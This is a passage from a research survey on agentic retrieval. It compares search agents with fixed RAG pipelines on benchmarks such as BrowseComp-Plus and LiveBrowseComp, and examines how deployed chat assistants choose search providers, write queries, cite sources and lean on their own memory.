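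The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench. On one part of BRIGHT, where each question has about seven relevant documents, GPT-5-mini's Recall@1 was only 4.8%, slightly below plain BM25's 5.4%. Recall@1 is a harsh measure for such questions, but Suresh and colleagues also attribute the result to their design, which steers the model toward a few valuable documents rather than broad coverage. In trial deployments, they send simple questions to traditional RAG and use the agent only for complex ones.

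### BrowseComp-Plus: hard questions over a fixed collection

OpenAI's BrowseComp test contains 1,266 questions. Researchers usually ran it with live web search, so a better score could come from a better agent, a better search engine or a change in the web since the last test. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this uncertainty by introducing a fixed corpus for the questions. Liu and Zhu later used this corpus for their comparison of six agents.

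The original questions came with answers but no sources. Chen, Ma and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3, which searched the web for pages supporting every clue. After questions were dropped because of formatting errors, refusals or pages that could not be downloaded, 1,005 remained. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages supported each answer, and 830 questions passed.

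To make the search difficult, the researchers also needed documents that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and up to 100 Google results for each query went into the corpus. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. The average question has 76 misleading documents and 6.1 with supporting evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

Each agent received the same search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of the five best documents. The researchers then replaced BM25 with an embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and changed nothing else.

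| Agent | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings | Searches with BM25 | Searches with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1, 32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

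Better retrieval raised every agent's accuracy, by 14 percentage points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1, and slightly reduced the number of searches. The owner's choice of retriever therefore still matters when a model writes the queries.

The same data can be used to estimate how much autonomy contributes. When the whole question is used as a single query, the embedding retriever places 47.7% of the evidence documents among its first 100 results. GPT-5 sent about 22 queries with five results each, so it saw at most about 109 results per question on average, and these included 79.0% of the evidence. The gap is larger with BM25, where a single query finds 4.7% of the evidence and GPT-5's searches find 61.7%. Keyword search does poorly on the original question because the question doesn't contain the words that would identify the answer. GPT-5 does better because it discovers those words as it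 searches.

These questions suit an agent unusually well because their writers made them hard to look up. Chen, Ma and colleagues also did not test a fixed pipeline that splits questions into parts, which would have narrowed the gap.

Another experiment varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which has low, medium and high settings. With embedding search, moving from low to high raised the model's accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6% and its average number of searches from 1.9 to 23.9. The model also reasoned longer at the high setting, so the extra searches may not account for the whole gain.

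Finding the documents is harder than answering from them. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the evidence documents, but 35.4% when it had to search. The labels that identify the evidence documents also let other researchers remove them from the corpus and observe how agents respond.

### Searching files without an index

In all these systems the agent writes the query, but a retriever chosen by someone else determines what counts as a match. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the retriever. In its method, direct corpus interaction, the agent works on the raw files with ordinary terminal tools. It can run grep, which prints every line containing a given piece of text. It can also chain such filters, open part of a file or write a short script.

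Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 69.0% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the embedding retriever and 80.0% with terminal tools, while the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Both versions were search agents, so the result reflects the search tool more than the model's freedom to write its own queries. The terminal version also ran inside Claude Code, a more capable harness, which may account for some of the gain.

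In a smaller test with a minimal harness and 100 of the questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 45% with the embedding retriever and 61% with only grep and a file reader. Grep and the file reader cost less per question and took about as many tool calls. A full set of terminal commands raised accuracy to 73% but cost twice as much as the retriever.

The terminal agent did not win by finding more. It reached 28% of the documents containing answers, on average, while the agent with the retriever reached 57%. Li and colleagues also measured how precisely each agent narrowed its reading. They divided documents into segments of equal length and scored an excerpt of a segments from a document of b segments as

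$$1 - \frac{\log a}{\log b}$$

Shorter excerpts score higher, so 10 segments from a 100-segment document score 0.5 and a single segment scores 1. The terminal agent averaged 0.48 and the retriever agent 0.22. In the full test with Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent correctly answered 176 questions that the retriever agent got wrong. For 142 of these, the retriever agent had found at least one document containing the answer, but it failed to extract the answer or could not find the next document.

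This design makes it simpler for the owner to control what can be searched and to check what the agent looked for. The list of files is the list of searchable material, so a deleted file is gone at the next search, with no index to rebuild. The commands also show the exact text the agent searched for. But the method does not scale well. Li and colleagues added unrelated documents to the corpus for a 100-question sample. At 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points and the number of tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the limit on tool calls.

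Indexed search handles a growing corpus better. Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded their corpus to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size, though their paper describes the increase as about tenfold. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embedding search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They ran this test with only two weak agents, so the results are weak evidence of how a strong agent would perform.

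### Several hops without an agent

A fixed procedure can follow some chains of facts, even though questions that need several hops seem to call for a model that writes queries. *SAG2* (Wu, Liang and Li, 2026) uses the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage gives Hort's birthplace as Montebello, New York, and another puts Montebello in Rockland County. The county passage has few words in common with the question, but a fixed procedure can link the two passages because both contain the name Montebello.

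Their system begins with the 100 best BM25 matches for the question. A scoring model estimates whether each passage supplies a fact needed for the answer. The system takes 20 terms, preferably rare ones, from the ten best passages and searches for each term separately. It does this at most twice and then ranks everything again. The scoring model influences which terms the system searches for next, but no model writes a query, and the designers set the number of rounds.

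On MuSiQue, BM25 alone placed 54.5% of the supporting passages in the top ten, and SAG2 placed 86.6%. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol that could call SAG2 up to three times reached 95.4%. On HotpotQA, where SAG2 already found 99.0%, the agent added 0.65 points. A smaller agent using BM25 on MuSiQue found 83.9%, slightly less than SAG2 found without an agent. The same agent using SAG2 found 91.6%. Much of the apparent benefit of autonomy on multi-hop questions therefore comes from searching again with words from earlier results, which a fixed rule can also do.

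### A search agent as a component

A system can also give a model control of the search without letting it write the answer. Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues released one such model, T-Search, with open weights (*T-Search*, 2026). It takes a question and returns at most ten ranked passages, each with a one-line reason. A separate model, chosen by the system's owner, then writes the answer.

The search runs for up to five rounds, and in each the agent writes queries and reads the results. Before starting another round, it must save the passages worth keeping, note which parts of the question remain open and set a goal for the next round. Only these notes and passages carry over. The harness blocks further searching once a round has used 75% of its context, requires at least five searches before the agent may move on, and prevents it from finishing early while half or more of the listed parts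 remain unresolved.

T-Search was trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of the required passages that appeared in its final list, so training did not require judging answers. Across seven benchmarks in English and Russian, its ten passages contained 56.0% of the relevant evidence, compared with 41.5% for the model it was built from. Merging the lists from three runs raised T-Search's share to 61.3%.

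The retriever can be exchanged without retraining, and the choice again affected performance. The average score ranged from 49.4% with a small embedding model to 62.9% when a language model reranked the default retriever's results. Of the retrievers tested, BM25 was the best on some benchmarks and the worst on BrowseComp-Plus.

As in the classic pipeline, the answering model receives few enough passages for a person to read them all, at most ten however long the search. The public demonstration also shows every query, saved passage and rejected action. A model writes the reasons attached to the passages, and Tsymboi and colleagues warn that these can be wrong. T-Search can use a company's index or a live web search, so adopting it determines who writes the queries but not what can be searched.

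### Where autonomy adds little

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin et al., 2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that had separate modules for routing, rewriting and reranking. The agent was better at rewriting queries, averaging 55.6 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality across four datasets. A pipeline that rewrote every query in the same way averaged 52.8, and one that did no rewriting averaged 50.3.

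The agent was worse at improving a poor set of results. With reranking and rewriting, the pipeline averaged 49.5 on two datasets, compared with 45.5 for the plain pipeline. The agent, which could search again instead, averaged 43.9. It searched again in only about 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then got back were the same. Overall, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and took 1.5 times as long.

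The agent also had to decide whether to search at all. It did so almost perfectly for finance and English-grammar questions. On FEVER claims, which could be about any topic, it searched in only 49% of the cases that called for a search. Ferrazzi and colleagues describe the problem as too much searching, but their recall figure means that the agent searched too little. For an owner, failing to search is more serious than writing a poor query, because the answer then comes from the agent's parametric knowledge and the corpus has no effect on it.

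Agents have had mixed results in searching for scientific papers. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), the better single-search methods found about 21% of the relevant papers in their top 100 results, while agents found 27 to 31%. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests the search for papers that inspired new research, agents did no better than plain retrieval. The first search used the query as written and returned about two-thirds of the relevant papers that an agent ever saw, and later searches added few. An agent restricted to commands like grep kept only 8% of the relevant papers that the retriever covered. A paper that inspires an idea may share no exact phrase with it, and there may be no intermediate fact connecting the two for an agent to follow.

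Agents can also take longer to search. *Beyond Semantic Similarity: Performance and Costs of Agentic Retrieval for Complex Tasks* (2026), which is separate from Li and colleagues' work, reports that an agent averaged 107 seconds per query on one document-search benchmark, compared with 0.67 seconds for ordinary retrieval. However, the agent adapted to different kinds of task without any changes, and did so better than the specialised systems in the comparison.

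### Matters of degree

The two-by-two table simplifies both properties. The pipeline in the Taiwanese study sent several queries, SAG2 searches again by rule, and T-Search chooses its queries within limits that its harness enforces. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) describes another intermediate design, for finding datasets, in which a language model interprets the request but ordinary code does the indexing, filtering and scoring. The paper's reason is that errors and repeated runs become hard to compare when a model controls the tools directly.

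Systems also differ in how open-ended their sources are. A company's document store changes whenever an employee saves a file, so any list of its contents is soon out of date. A domain allowlist, which limits web searches to chosen sites, is more open than a listed collection but less open than the whole web. Some systems widen their search during a single run. Suresh and colleagues cite Corrective RAG, which searches a collection first and can turn to the web when the results look poor. An owner who inspects only the collection will miss the sources behind some of the system's answers.

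On a fixed collection, letting a model direct its own searches helps most when a question lacks the words that would find its evidence, or when the evidence is deep in long documents. It helps little when one well-built search already finds what is needed, and in that case it can lead the model away from a correct result. The collection's owner can still decide which documents it contains and how the retriever ranks them, but can no longer determine in advance which documents the model will see for a given question.

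## How deployed assistants search the web

Many people use search agents without setting one up, because chat assistants such as ChatGPT now decide when to search the open web and what to search for. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces this process from the user's prompt to the finished answer in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

### Donated conversations and a controlled test

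European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Amani and colleagues recruited 613 people who requested their chat histories and donated them, a total of 171,264 conversations. The exports contain prompts and answers and, depending on the platform, queries, search results and citations. ChatGPT accounts for 84% of the conversations and for 42,273 answers that used web search. The other platforms each account for only 1,696 to 3,004 such answers, so their figures are less certain. Users of different platforms may also ask about different things.

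To compare models, the researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to a 2026 model from each company through its API, the interface that developers build on. The prompts came from the ChatGPT conversations, where half had triggered a web search. Each was the first message of a conversation and contained no personal information, so the test leaves out much ordinary use. A company's API can also behave differently from its app, which has its own harness.

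### Deciding whether to search

GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of the 1,000 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The GPT figure is surprisingly low, because ChatGPT had searched on 500 of these prompts when users first sent them. A different model version or different instructions in the app could explain the drop from 500 to 140.

To test how instructions affect searching, the researchers used three OpenAI models whose system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) had been extracted and published by other people. They copied the web search rules from each model's prompt and gave them to the other two. o4-mini is instructed to err on the side of browsing too much. It searched in response to 634 prompts with its own rules and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's more detailed rules. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 searches with its own rules to 169 with o4-mini's. With identical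 rules, o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. A developer can therefore influence how often a model searches, but the choice of model matters more.

To find out whether searching helped, Amani and colleagues reran the prompts for which each model had searched, this time with search turned off. GPT-5.6 Luna graded both answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Factuality without | Completeness with search | Completeness without |
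|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.52 | 2.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.30 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.13 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.91 |

Searching made three models' answers more factual and complete. Claude's answers became slightly more complete but slightly less factual, and their relevance fell from 3.85 to 3.72. The models' results come from different sets of prompts, so they can't be used to rank the models. Claude probably searched on many prompts it could have answered from memory, which would limit the benefit of searching but wouldn't explain the declines in factuality and relevance.

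Claude's 0.12-point drop in factuality may not be real. It is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, but the model that graded the answers could still be biased. When three people graded 30 answers, the model's factuality grade was within one point of their median only 67% of the time. The people also agreed with each other on factuality barely more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.005, where 1 is perfect agreement). The other models' gains of half a point or more are more convincing.

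When the models chose not to search, their answers received higher grades on every measure. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. However, the prompts answered without searching may have been easier, and the researchers didn't rerun them with search forced on. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), by some of the same researchers, is less favourable to the models' judgment. It compared models' perceived need for a tool with the need measured in tests, and found that a tool call can bring no benefit or even make an answer worse. For six open models, a small predictor using the model's internal activations predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the model itself did.

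In the donated conversations, the share of answers that used search rose over time on all four platforms. Questions about travel, shopping and weather triggered search most often, and those about programming and mathematics rarely did.

### Writing the queries

When the assistants did search, Claude sent an average of 1.8 queries per prompt, DeepSeek 2.6, ChatGPT 3.1 and Grok 4.6. Some prompts led to well over ten queries. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries in parallel, while Claude sent one at a time. Through the APIs, only GPT-5.3-chat searched in parallel. The harness probably accounts for much of this difference, so a developer can't assume a model will search through the API as it does in the company's app.

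The queries were much shorter than the prompts. Nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. The queries were still longer than the two to four terms people typically enter into a search engine.

About 80% of the terms in the first queries appeared in the conversation history, and 30% appeared in the latest prompt (a term can appear in both). The latest prompt is therefore a poor guide to what the assistant will search for. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories from other conversations. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a vegan user in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants. ChatGPT may then search for good vegan restaurants in that city. Another user could ask the same question and get different sources.

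In later rounds, search results supplied a meaningful share of the new terms on Grok, but only a small share on ChatGPT and Claude, where the conversation remained the main source. DeepSeek's exports didn't include the text of its queries. Few terms came from the models' parametric knowledge, though the share grew with each round. Amani and colleagues caution that they can't separate these origins cleanly, because a term that appears in a search result may have come from the model's parametric knowledge instead. They studied everyday requests, while other researchers have studied where queries come from on much harder questions.

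The queries became more specific from one round to the next. A model scored each query from 1 to 5 for how precisely it stated a time, a place and an entity. On the entity scale, "laptop" scores 1, "Dell laptop" scores 3 and an exact model number scores 5. Average scores rose on all three scales, and human graders agreed with the model at least 90% of the time on a sample of 30. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT searches for the development of such drugs, reads the results, and then searches for conference news about one drug, CHS-114. The first results can therefore determine which drugs the assistant investigates next.

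### What the search engine returns

Each platform sends the queries to a search engine, which determines the pages available to the model. The donated conversations show how many pages the search engine returned, but only where the exports recorded the queries.

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Pages per query | Pages per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
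| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 |

Amani and colleagues point out that a Google search returns far more results. But few people look at most of them. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, counted an average of 10.3 links on the first page of Google or Bing, and cite earlier work that found under 1% of Google clicks went to the second page. An assistant may therefore receive about as many pages per query as a person looks at. Unlike an assistant, a person can see the ranked list, skip a site they distrust and look further down.

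A few websites supply a large share of the results. The ten most common sites accounted for 21% of the pages returned to ChatGPT in the donated conversations and 32% of those returned to Grok. In the controlled test, the figures were 48% for GPT-5.3-chat, based on only 140 prompts, and 29% for Grok.

The most common sites in search results also differ between platforms. Reddit and YouTube were the top sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's results and ranked high in DeepSeek's, but Amani and colleagues report that they were absent from Claude's. Claude's results came most often from programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. DeepSeek's included many pages from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform that didn't appear in the other three assistants' results.

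Some of the difference in sites could reflect the users, since people who ask Claude about code will get programming sites. The controlled test removed differences between users, and the models' results still came from different sites. But each model decided which prompts to search for and wrote its own queries, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the search engine.

Although assistants select few pages for each answer, they don't necessarily use fewer websites overall. Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries through six AI search products and through Google and Bing. The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, but their citations were spread slightly more evenly across websites than the links from Google and Bing. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in the AI products. People who switch from Google to an assistant therefore get a different selection of web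 pages, and a smaller one for each question.

### The search provider as a hidden selector

In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions three times, changing only the commercial search service. The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. But Brave's search results alone contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 for each of the other services. Brave's excerpts were much longer, which may account for part of its lead.

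The agent answered 44 of the questions correctly with at least one of the three services, far more than with any one service. Some of that difference would probably appear even if the agent ran three times with the same service, because its answers vary between runs. Still, an owner who compared only accuracy scores would conclude that the services were interchangeable, although they gave the agent different evidence.

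The search engine can affect the quality of an assistant's sources as much as the model does. *SourceBench* (2026) paired two DeepSeek models, one with reasoning and one without, with the best and the worst search tools in its tests. It concluded that a good search tool can substitute for advanced reasoning.

Users often can't tell which search engine an assistant uses. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT sometimes sends queries to other search providers and ranks results by "multiple factors", which the page doesn't list. OpenAI names Bing as a recipient of queries from business and education customers. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Rudzki examined data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser in mid-2026. He found signs that ChatGPT used OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside providers. In August, an experiment favouring OpenAI's index for shopping was running in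 8% of chats. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. If he is right, two people who ask ChatGPT the same question on the same day may get results from different engines.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, identified Claude's search engine as Brave after noticing that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of outside companies that process customer data. He had Claude run a search, and its ten results exactly matched Brave's. A later copy of the list, published by ConductAtlas, includes both Brave and TurboPuffer under web search.

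Business deals also determine what a search engine can return. In 2024 Reddit blocked crawlers from search engines other than Google, which had paid for access. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that engines without access to Google's index had stopped returning new Reddit posts. Reddit also licenses its content for use in OpenAI's AI tools, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of a related case. Reddit has no such arrangement with Anthropic, which it sued in June 2025 for collecting its content with bots, Fortune (2025) reported. These deals may explain why Reddit is missing from Claude's results, but they don't explain why YouTube is also missing. Amani and colleagues don't explain either absence.

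The sources an assistant selects can change without notice. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped sharply in August 2026, and *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Southern, 2026) found that the usual explanation didn't establish the cause. The drop also depends on the question, as *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer in which six of the eight citations went to a single Reddit forum. In November, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by as much as 90% while their Google rankings stayed the same. The domain preferences that Amani and colleagues measured may therefore already be out of date.

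With an open corpus, the search provider usually decides what the model can find, rather than the system's owner. The owner of a fixed pipeline chose the documents and the retriever, while a ChatGPT user chooses neither. A developer who turns on a company's built-in web search normally accepts the search engine that comes with it.

Some organisations can choose who runs their assistant's web searches. Anthropic documents a version of its Claude desktop app in which the company that hosts the model runs searches by default, but an organisation can switch to Brave, Tavily or Exa, or to its own search server. With another commercial provider, an outside company still selects the results. An organisation can select them itself by running a server that searches its own index, but the model then no longer searches the open web.

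### From results to the answer

The assistants cite only some of the pages they receive. In the donated conversations, DeepSeek cited 34% of the pages, Claude 20%, ChatGPT 13% and Grok less than 2%. Grok averaged 0.7 citations per answer in its app but 5.7 through the API, where it cited 26% of the pages. Zhang and colleagues also found that Grok's app cited no website in 82% of its answers.

On every platform, about 95% or more of the cited pages came from the search results, and the models supplied the rest from memory. The cited pages tended to come from sites ranked higher on Tranco than those in the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but Tranco ranks sites by popularity, not reliability.

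To find where the answers' content came from, the researchers divided each answer into individual claims. A model then compared each claim with the text of the cited pages and the other search results. A claim is grounded if a retrieved document supports it. Across the platforms and the controlled test, the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported additional claims.

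Another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. A reader who checked every citation would find no source for these claims. The assistant may not have used the uncited pages, though, since the facts could have come from its training data. The wide range may be partly due to the method, because a different model judged each platform. On a sample of 30, the judges' verdicts matched the human majority 93% of the time.

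*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measured the gap more directly by counting the relevant websites that a system visited but didn't cite. The median was five per answer for Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, and zero for GPT-4o. The zero is apparently because OpenAI's logs listed only the pages that the model cited, so a developer's records may not show the gap at all.

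The remaining claims, at least 15 to 20%, were not supported by any page the search returned. They also received the lowest factuality grades on every platform. On ChatGPT they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. Some may have had a source that changed or became inaccessible before the researchers collected its text. Most of them probably came from the model's parametric knowledge, so changing the search engine or restricting sources would not remove them.

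## How a model's own knowledge steers its searches

When a question is hard, a search agent may guess an answer from its parametric knowledge and search for that guess. The search tool returns documents about the guess, which can confirm it if it is correct, but if it is wrong, the document with the correct answer may never appear because no query pointed to it. The small agent that wrongly named Sam Peckinpah as a film's director probably made this mistake.

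A model's own knowledge influences which documents it retrieves, so replacing the model can change the evidence behind an answer even if the index stays the same.

*FALCA* (2026), which proposes a training method for search agents, describes how such a mistake can sustain itself. The agent looks for evidence to support an early candidate and rarely tries to disprove it, and what it finds then biases its later searches.

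### Three tests for reliance on memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three tests of whether agents search to discover answers or mainly to confirm what they already know. The first was a closed-book test in which six models answered questions from four benchmarks without tools. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right (pass@4). On BrowseComp, which is meant to require long web searches, scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

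Search tools raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 20.4% to 69.8% and MiniMax M2.5's from 44.5% to 73.0%. The final scores are close, but MiniMax reached more than half of its score without searching. Some correct closed-book answers may have been lucky guesses, because the prompt told models to make their best guess when unsure and they had four attempts.

The second test used BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection in which people have marked the documents that support each answer. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and left the irrelevant and misleading ones, so agents could search as usual but could not find support for the correct answer. Average pass@4 across six models was 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% with the depleted collection. Every model did worse with search than without it. MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, by 36.5 points to 8.0%, followed by Kimi K2.6, which fell 23.2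 points to 2.3%.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the fall as a sign that agents use search to confirm their guesses and search without direction when they find no confirmation. But the two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, while the prompt for most of the search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. The scoring counts a missing answer as wrong, so an agent that declined to answer for lack of evidence gets the same score as one misled by a document.

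The low scores are partly good news for an owner, because the agents did not simply answer from memory. Once the documents were removed, the agents no longer gave most of the answers that the models could give from memory.

The third test traced where the key information in each query first appeared. A query counted as model-originated if that information appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in any retrieved document. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. This measure probably overstates the role of memory, because conclusions the model draws from several retrieved pages also appear first in its reasoning.

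### Questions too recent to remember

*LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of the same name, with 335 questions that models should not be able to answer from memory. Annotators wrote them from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Each question depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and the researchers filtered out widely reported events. They also dropped a question if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes.

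Without search, no model scored above 2%. With search, the 11 models in the study scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four attempts. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
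| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but beat GLM 5.1 on the recent questions. Runs that ended after only a few searches were common on BrowseComp but rare on the recent questions. Both differences would be expected if some models had been using their BrowseComp searches to confirm answers they remembered.

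People did about equally well on both sets, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the recent ones, so the new questions are probably not much harder. The search engine is a more plausible alternative explanation, because all the agents used the same service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly.

A model's memory can still help with parts of these questions. One question describes a vulnerable software product partly through the World Health Organization, whose acronym is also an English pronoun. A model can solve that clue without searching, but it can't recall a vulnerability that became public after its training. Almost none of the 28 to 43% could have come from remembering the answers, so agents can find answers they don't know.

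### Right answers without the key document

Liu and Zhu appear to contradict the closed-book results. They analysed 4,919 trajectories from their six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. The second figure seems far too low if models can answer up to 44.5% of such questions from memory.

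Differences in models and scoring explain most of the conflict. The 44.5% figure is for MiniMax M2.5, which Liu and Zhu did not test. The three models in both studies (GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) average 23.8% closed-book. That average counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, while Liu and Zhu scored a single run. Accuracy per attempt could therefore be anywhere from about 6% (a quarter of 23.8%), if each solved question was solved only once, to 23.8%, if every attempt at those questions succeeded.

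The closed-book score is also the wrong comparison for Liu and Zhu's 2.2%, because their unsuccessful agents had search tools but failed to find the key document. The test with the evidence removed is much closer to that situation. In that test, the three shared models averaged 6.2%, or between 1.6% and 6.2% per attempt, a range that includes 2.2%. The match is only approximate, because Liu and Zhu's figure includes three other agents. Their 366 questions also exclude those on which every agent found the document, where memory may help most.

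The studies therefore agree that a search agent rarely answers correctly without the right document, but they don't settle how the successful agents found it. Liu and Zhu count a retrieval success even when an agent already remembers the answer, searches for it and retrieves a page confirming it. They acknowledge that their result "cannot separate query skill from knowledge-informed querying".

An agent may retrieve supporting documents many times and need only one of them, which may explain why the studies also seem to disagree about whether agents use what they find. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that GLM 5.1 used supporting evidence after only 24.7% of the searches that returned it, yet the same model answered 74.1% of Liu and Zhu's questions correctly. The 24.7% figure counts each retrieval separately, and evidence counts as used only if it appears in the model's reasoning or answer within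 three rounds.

Two of Liu and Zhu's examples show how much a search depends on the guess. One question described a US state through clues about its capital, its population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country, and asked for the state bird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean the state could be outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It explained away the clues that didn't fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate state after another until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird.

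The outcome was reversed on a question about the author of a 2020 article. Kimi K2.6 guessed details such as the video game *Animal Crossing* and used 90 turns without identifying the author. GLM 5.1 identified the author in 19 turns by adding and dropping constraints. Overall, GLM 5.1 was right on 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi K2.6 was right on 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong.

### Everyday questions need fewer guesses

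Amani and colleagues found that few query terms in ordinary conversations came from the models' memories, while *LiveBrowseComp* attributes more than half of all queries to the model. The first study counts terms, and the second counts whole queries. If the only remembered part of an eight-word query is a two-word name, Amani and colleagues would count two terms from memory, while *LiveBrowseComp* would probably count the whole query as model-originated. The name may decide what the search returns, even though it is only a quarter of the query.

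BrowseComp questions also differ from everyday searches. They omit the name that would make the search easy, so an agent has to propose candidates, whereas a person looking for a restaurant or a laptop usually supplies most of the words the search needs. In both studies, the model's own contribution grows in later rounds, which suggests that it is smaller in short everyday searches.

Neither method can show with certainty that a query drew on the model's memory. Amani and colleagues' low figure is good evidence that everyday queries mostly reuse the user's words, but weaker evidence about how an assistant behaves when a user asks a hard research question.

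### Planted guesses in invented worlds

Xiao and Yu (2026) used invented facts in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* to study the effect of a starting point without interference from the models' memory. They generated 1,000 collections, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events. Ten models searched these collections with a keyword tool and chose which results to open.

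The first experiment changed only the order of the results. In one collection, three documents correctly listed Ines Ashdown as the director of a symposium, and two listed Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Across the collections, putting the document with the wrong answer first made models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models.

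When the models received all the relevant documents in full instead of searching, order detectably affected only one model. However, agents in the search condition had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. GLM-5's small effect is also less impressive than it looks, because the model declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials.

Models failed in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened a document supporting the right one, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the other trials. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening a document that supported the right one.

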